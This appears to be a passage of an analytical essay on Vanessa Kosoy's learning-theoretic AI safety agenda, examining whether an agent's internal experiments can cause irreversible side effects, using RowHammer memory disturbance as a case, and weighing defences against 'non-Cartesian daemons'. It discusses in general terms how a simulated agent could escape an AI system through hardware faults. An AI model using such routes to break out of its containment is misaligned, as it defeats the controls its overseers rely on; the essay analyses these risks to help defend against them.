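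Damage that people can repair isn't a trap. A million experiments, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a breakdown, cause one breakdown on average, and if a breakdown means losing a day's work, the agent can keep learning. Kosoy's argument from learnability is therefore strongest for harm that nobody can undo, which is also the harm that designers have most reason to take into account.

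### Whether ignoring the effects is fair

Kosoy's second reason comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Some critics object that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky answers that a decision problem is fair if it depends only on the agent's decisions, not on how the agent makes them. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the predictor fills the box for any agent that would take it alone, whatever the agent's reasoning. A problem in which the predictor paid only agents with an even number of lines in their source code would be unfair, and missing the payment would not count against any decision theory.

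Kosoy applies the same principle to learning. In her view, an agent's experiments are part of its internal thought process, so their side effects should not count against it.

She also uses fairness to justify how the definition treats chance. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, which Kosoy and others personify as an opponent called Murphy. If the agent tested a description on a fixed list of 1,000 inputs, Murphy could make the description correct on exactly those inputs and wrong elsewhere. Random tests prevent this, but they can still fail by chance. If a million copies of the agent each run the tests described earlier, about 43 will miss an error that affects 1% of inputs. A strict worst-case calculation could treat those failures as a serious fault. Kosoy's formula instead can score the agent's policy as a slightly different policy with a lower loss, adding a penalty for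 the distance between the two. This makes the agent responsible for its decisions more than for the exact probabilities behind them.

Kosoy accepts that critics could accuse her of departing from priorism, the view that an agent should follow whatever policy looked best under its prior, before it learned anything. Her agent can depart from that policy when it bets on a digit of π that it has not calculated. Suppose a predictor asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays it $10,000 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. Before the agent knows the digit, its best policy is to agree to pay. If the predictor uses the same odd digit in every round, Kosoy's agent eventually learns the digit and refuses. If the predictor uses a new digit each time, the agent keeps paying. Kosoy argues that this may resolve a tension Demski had observed between priorism and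 learning, but she leaves the exact conditions for later research.

The fairness argument is reasonable as a rule for comparing policies. In a fair problem, two programs that compute the same policy must earn the same return. The battery robot's problem is therefore unfair, and a theorist has grounds not to blame the policy for the reward lost under q. But the robot still loses that reward, and anyone choosing between p and q needs to know about it. Fairness is a reason to leave side effects out of an agent's score, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Kosoy treats their danger as a separate question.

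It is also debatable whether running an experiment is part of how the agent decides or a separate decision. The Learner chooses which programs to run, and models of metareasoning treat such a choice as an action that uses resources. If it counts as an action in Kosoy's model too, Yudkowsky's principle gives no reason to ignore its consequences. The principle fits better when the effect comes from something the agent did not choose, such as how an engineer wired the processor.

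### Effects that the theory can represent

AIXI's hypotheses cannot represent the side effects of running the agent's algorithm. The hypotheses in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* can, and its loss function can also take the computations themselves into account. Kosoy's definition of learning ignores all such effects, including mindcrime, for experiments on the Simulator.

In the example of the terrible news, the theory gave the agent a reason to use a rule of thumb instead of simulating the person's brain. But the definition gives the agent no such reason if it runs the simulation during training and the Controller ends up behaving the same either way.

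The agent can still believe that its experiments have side effects. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns against an agent that dogmatically believes they never do, because it might simulate a malign agent that then escapes, which is one form of non-Cartesian daemon. An agent that assigns side effects a probability of 0 will keep it at 0 whatever it observes. If it starts at one in a million, evidence that is a million times more likely with side effects than without them will raise the probability to about one half.

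But correct beliefs don't help if the score gives the agent no reason to act on them. An agent could satisfy Kosoy's definition while being nearly certain that its next experiment will ruin the machine. The designers would have to prevent that experiment another way, such as by limiting what the Simulator can run or shaping the agent's prior. In her plan for an aligned AI, Kosoy says that shaping the prior against side effects might make the system less capable, and that better models will be needed to tell whether the loss is small or unavoidable.

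## Programs that disturb the hardware they run on

Kosoy's case for unlimited experiments relies on most programs doing no irreversible harm when they run. She mentions code that exploits a hardware flaw as a likely exception. The best-documented flaw of this kind is in computer memory. On many memory chips, a program can change another program's data just by reading its own.

### How reading one row changes another

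Most computers use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any cell in it. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row at regular intervals. Opening a row speeds up the leakage from its neighbours. If the chip opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a nearby row can lose so much charge that its bit changes, a fault called RowHammer.

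Suppose a cell starts with 100 units of charge, counts as a 1 while it holds more than 50, and loses 20 units between refreshes. If each opening of an adjacent row drains another 0.001 units, the bit changes after 30,000 openings. If a smaller cell started with 80 units and all else were equal, 10,000 openings would be enough. These numbers are invented, but real chips follow the same pattern. According to *JENGA* (2026), cells hold less charge as manufacturers shrink them, which makes them more vulnerable, though typically only some of the cells on a chip are vulnerable.

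Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, made the first broad measurement. They tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and produced errors in 110 (85%). *RowHammer* (2016), a later summary, adds that the earliest affected module dated from 2010 and that every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. Programs that made many memory accesses also caused errors on ordinary Intel and AMD computers. The 85% applies only to the modules tested, but errors in so many modules from all three manufacturers could not be due to a single bad batch.

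### Newer memory and graphics processors

Researchers have since found related faults. *PuDHammer* (2025) describes RowPress, in which a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) examines disturbance along columns of cells. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) concludes that previously proposed mechanisms do not fully explain the errors found in experiments. Engineers therefore have to base their protections on measurements of real chips.

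*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such errors on NVIDIA graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, and found that they could reduce the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%. One changed bit can matter this much because some bits affect a number's value far more than others. In a common 16-bit format, changing the least important bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while changing the most important bit of its exponent gives 32,768. The first change might not affect a network, but the second could produce a value that outweighs every other number in a calculation.

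The fault has so far been rarer on graphics processors than in ordinary memory. *GPUThor* (2026) reviews four earlier studies, which found only tens of changed bits in each bank, a large block of rows. Error correction, which stores extra bits to detect and repair small errors, had been enough to protect against these changes. *GPUThor* reports a stronger form of the fault that affects processors even with error correction on. The first of the four earlier studies used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. The H100s common in large training runs use high-bandwidth memory, but *ColumnDisturb* cites a detailed study of disturbance in an earlier generation of that memory.

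### An assumption about hardware

An operating system gives each program a region of memory that it may write to. Let m(x) be the content of address x before a program runs and m′(x) its content afterwards. Anyone who relies on this protection assumes that

m′(x) = m(x) for every address x outside the program's region,

unless another program changes it. Kim and colleagues describe the same requirement in words, saying that an access to one address should not have "unintended side effects" on data at others. RowHammer breaks the rule because permissions apply to addresses, while the disturbance depends on which cells are physically close together.

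Suppose programs p and q calculate the same total from the same list of numbers. Program p reads each number once, while q makes the memory chip open one row repeatedly. Both return the correct total and neither writes outside its own memory, but q changes a bit in a row that belongs to another program. That running a program only returns its output is therefore an assumption about the hardware, and checking the output cannot confirm it.

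Most programs behave like p. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories, so repeated reads usually don't reach the main memory. This supports Kosoy's approximation for ordinary programs. But when the fault occurs, its consequences are harder to bound than those of a drained battery. The changed bit might be in an unused file, the operating system, or the agent's own code. If it is in the agent's code, the agent no longer runs the program that its designers analysed.

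### Non-Cartesian daemons

Faults like this could matter more if a program contained a process with goals of its own. Kosoy uses the word "daemon" for an intelligent agent that an AI simulates with some accuracy while reasoning, and whose harmful goals could take over the whole system's behaviour. In 2018 she divided daemons by how they affect the world. A Cartesian daemon works through the AI's official outputs, like the sub-agent in Demski and Garrabrant's example that proposes harmful plans to make money. A non-Cartesian daemon exploits a physical side effect of the computation or breaks the AI's software from inside.

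Kosoy expects regret bounds to deal with Cartesian daemons. If a proof shows that an AI's actions lose little reward, it doesn't matter whether a daemon suggested them. But such a proof covers only the official outputs, as Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. His examples of unintended outputs include radio signals sent by memory activity and an AI's escape from its restricted environment through a bug.

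An agent could run a daemon without meaning to. It might simulate a rival to predict what the rival will do, or test a theory of the universe in which intelligent beings exist. Suppose a simulation would improve the agent's decisions by 0.01, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that it contains a daemon that escapes and causes a loss of 1,000. The expected value of running it is

0.01 − 0.0001 × 1,000 = −0.09,

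so the agent should leave it alone. An agent that is certain computations have no side effects replaces the 0.0001 with 0, gets +0.01, and runs the simulation. This is the mistake that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns about.

Escape would still be difficult. A simulated agent acts in a simulated world and affects the real memory chip only through the simulation's reads and writes. To use RowHammer deliberately, it would have to work out that it is inside a computer, learn enough about the machine, and make the simulation access memory in a useful pattern. Kosoy has given several reasons to think that such an escape is unlikely or that designers could prevent it.

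### Training without outside observations

Kosoy's agent runs its experiments before it receives any observations from outside, so she argues that a process inside those experiments is unlikely to learn how to attack a computer.

A rough calculation supports her. If a daemon needed 40 bits of information about the machine and had to guess them all, each attempt would succeed with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even after a million attempts, the total risk would be about one in a million.

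However, a process that receives nothing from outside can still get information from the hardware it runs on. A program that stores data and later finds it altered gains information about the memory. If such results revealed 30 of the 40 bits, the chance per attempt would rise to about one in a thousand. Thompson's circuits evolved to rely on undocumented properties of a chip, although their evolution was guided by a score that measured the chip's real behaviour. Kosoy's definition doesn't represent this source of information, because it assumes that the Simulator reports correct results.

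The agent's starting beliefs are another source of knowledge about hardware. A prior rich enough to describe the physical universe also describes universes that contain computers, and a simulated engineer in one of them might know a lot about memory chips. An AI that began as a language model would have read about them. The argument is strongest for a learner that starts with very little knowledge, but probably no one would want to deploy such a learner.

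It also addresses only deliberate attacks. Disturbing memory by accident requires no knowledge, though an accidental change is more likely to crash the machine than to serve anyone's goals.

### What deployment takes into account

Kosoy argues that after training, any danger would come from the algorithm the Controller runs, which the optimization takes into account, and not from the details of how the hardware carries it out.

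This works for a daemon that acts through the Controller's outputs. If the program simulates a rival and then follows the rival's advice, the harm appears in the agent's actions, so a policy that avoids it scores better.

Memory disturbance depends on details that the argument leaves out. The same algorithm can be harmless when its data lies in one part of memory but change a neighbouring bit when it lies in another. It can also be harmless on one module but not on another, since only some cells are vulnerable. As with the battery robot, Kosoy's formula does not seem to separate p from q even when the algorithms differ. So this argument gives little protection against RowHammer.

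### An agent that makes itself safer

Kosoy also suggests that the agent could modify itself to reduce the danger, and that designers could give it actions for this. It might switch on error correction, refresh its memory more often, or refuse to run certain programs.

Whether the agent would use these actions depends on its beliefs. If it is certain there is no danger, it expects only drawbacks from them, such as the speed lost to error correction, and has no reason to take them. Kosoy accepts that the approach would probably require shaping the prior carefully.

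Her design also has a timing problem, because the agent takes outward actions only in deployment and so cannot use them to protect the machine during training. She raised a similar doubt in 2018 about an AI that designs its own defences against daemons, because somebody would still have to control the daemons until the AI could. Self-modification can also be a trap, since a bad change may remove the agent's ability to reverse it. The approach is therefore a useful addition to a system that is already fairly safe, but a poor first line of defence.

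### Randomising the code

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes randomizing the code slightly on each run and suggests that this may be related to quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the options from some trusted source and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the best 10%, rather than taking the best option it can find.

This gives a simple bound. Suppose a fraction r of all equivalent versions of a program would trigger a flaw, and the agent picks at random from the fastest fraction f. In the worst case, every dangerous version is among the fastest, so

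chance of triggering the flaw ≤ r/f.

If r is one in a million and f is one tenth, the risk is at most one in 100,000 per run.

The bound is useful only if r is small, and for memory disturbance that depends on what varies between versions. If the danger comes from a rare arrangement of instructions, most versions avoid it. But if the algorithm has to read the same data from main memory millions of times, every version may do so, and r could be close to 1. Moving the data to a random place would only change which data is at risk, since almost every row has neighbours.

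Randomization should therefore work better against daemons than against accidents. A daemon with a purpose may need to change several particular bits. If it needs to change ten, and random placement gives it an independent one in ten chance of hitting each, it succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. An accident can result from a single changed bit anywhere. The daemon's chances would improve if it could find out which version was running, so the random choices would have to stay hidden from it.

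### Stronger protections and their cost

One of two more demanding remedies in Kosoy's 2018 account is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. She thinks this could in theory eliminate non-Cartesian daemons completely, if the encryption is secure against quantum computers and nothing inside the machine can exploit physics more powerful than a quantum computer. The decryption key would have to stay far from the AI's hardware.

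Homomorphic encryption is a good defense against programs that deliberately disturb memory, because an encrypted calculation normally performs the same operations in the same order whatever the hidden data is. A simulated agent's decisions would then not affect which rows the chip opens. The encrypted program could still disturb memory by accident, but a daemon inside it could not choose when or where. However, encrypted programs run slowly. Kosoy and Byrnes both note that homomorphic encryption is extremely inefficient, and Kosoy worries that an AI protected this way could not compete with less careful projects.

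The other remedy is formal verification. Engineers would mathematically model the software, the hardware and its surroundings, then prove that nothing inside can break the system and that very little information can leave except through the official outputs. Kosoy thinks that reducing the leak to zero is probably physically impossible. The modelling would also be hard, and memory chips are one example. If current theories of a memory chip don't fully explain its errors, a valid proof based on those theories could still be wrong about the chip.

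Kosoy proposed leaving less dangerous side effects out of the agent's detailed predictions and treating them as Knightian uncertainty. If heat and delay can lower the reward by at most 0.1, an agent guaranteed 0.8 without them is still guaranteed 0.7 with them. Kosoy notes non-Cartesian daemons as a caveat. If an escaped daemon could reduce the reward to 0, the worst case is 0 whatever the agent does, so no useful guarantee is possible.

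### From measured faults to learned exploits

Experiments have shown that running a program can change memory outside its region, and that such changes can badly damage an AI model. In the studies described here, researchers who already knew about the fault wrote the programs that caused it. None of the studies reports a learning process that found the fault by itself, or a simulated agent that used it to pursue a goal, so that part of Kosoy's argument remains a conjecture.

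The easiest evidence to collect would be how often ordinary AI programs accidentally disturb memory. Operators could take two programs that should produce identical results, run both on the same memory modules, and compare the number of errors the memory detects. If one program consistently caused more errors, that would be a side effect of execution in a working AI system, though it wouldn't suggest that the program caused them on purpose.

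To test whether a learner could discover the fault, researchers would need an isolated machine that they were prepared to lose. They could train the learner on a task in which changed bits raise its score, without telling it about the fault, and see whether it learns to cause them. Success would show that selection can find and use this side effect, as it did with undocumented ones in Thompson's chip. It would not show that a daemon could do the same, because the score would have guided the learner towards the fault.

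To test Kosoy's argument about training, researchers would have to remove that guidance and all outside observations, then look for memory changes that consistently benefited some process inside the computation. They would also have to repeat the run, with the same program and starting data, on memory that resists disturbance. If the benefit disappeared, the memory fault would be the likely cause.
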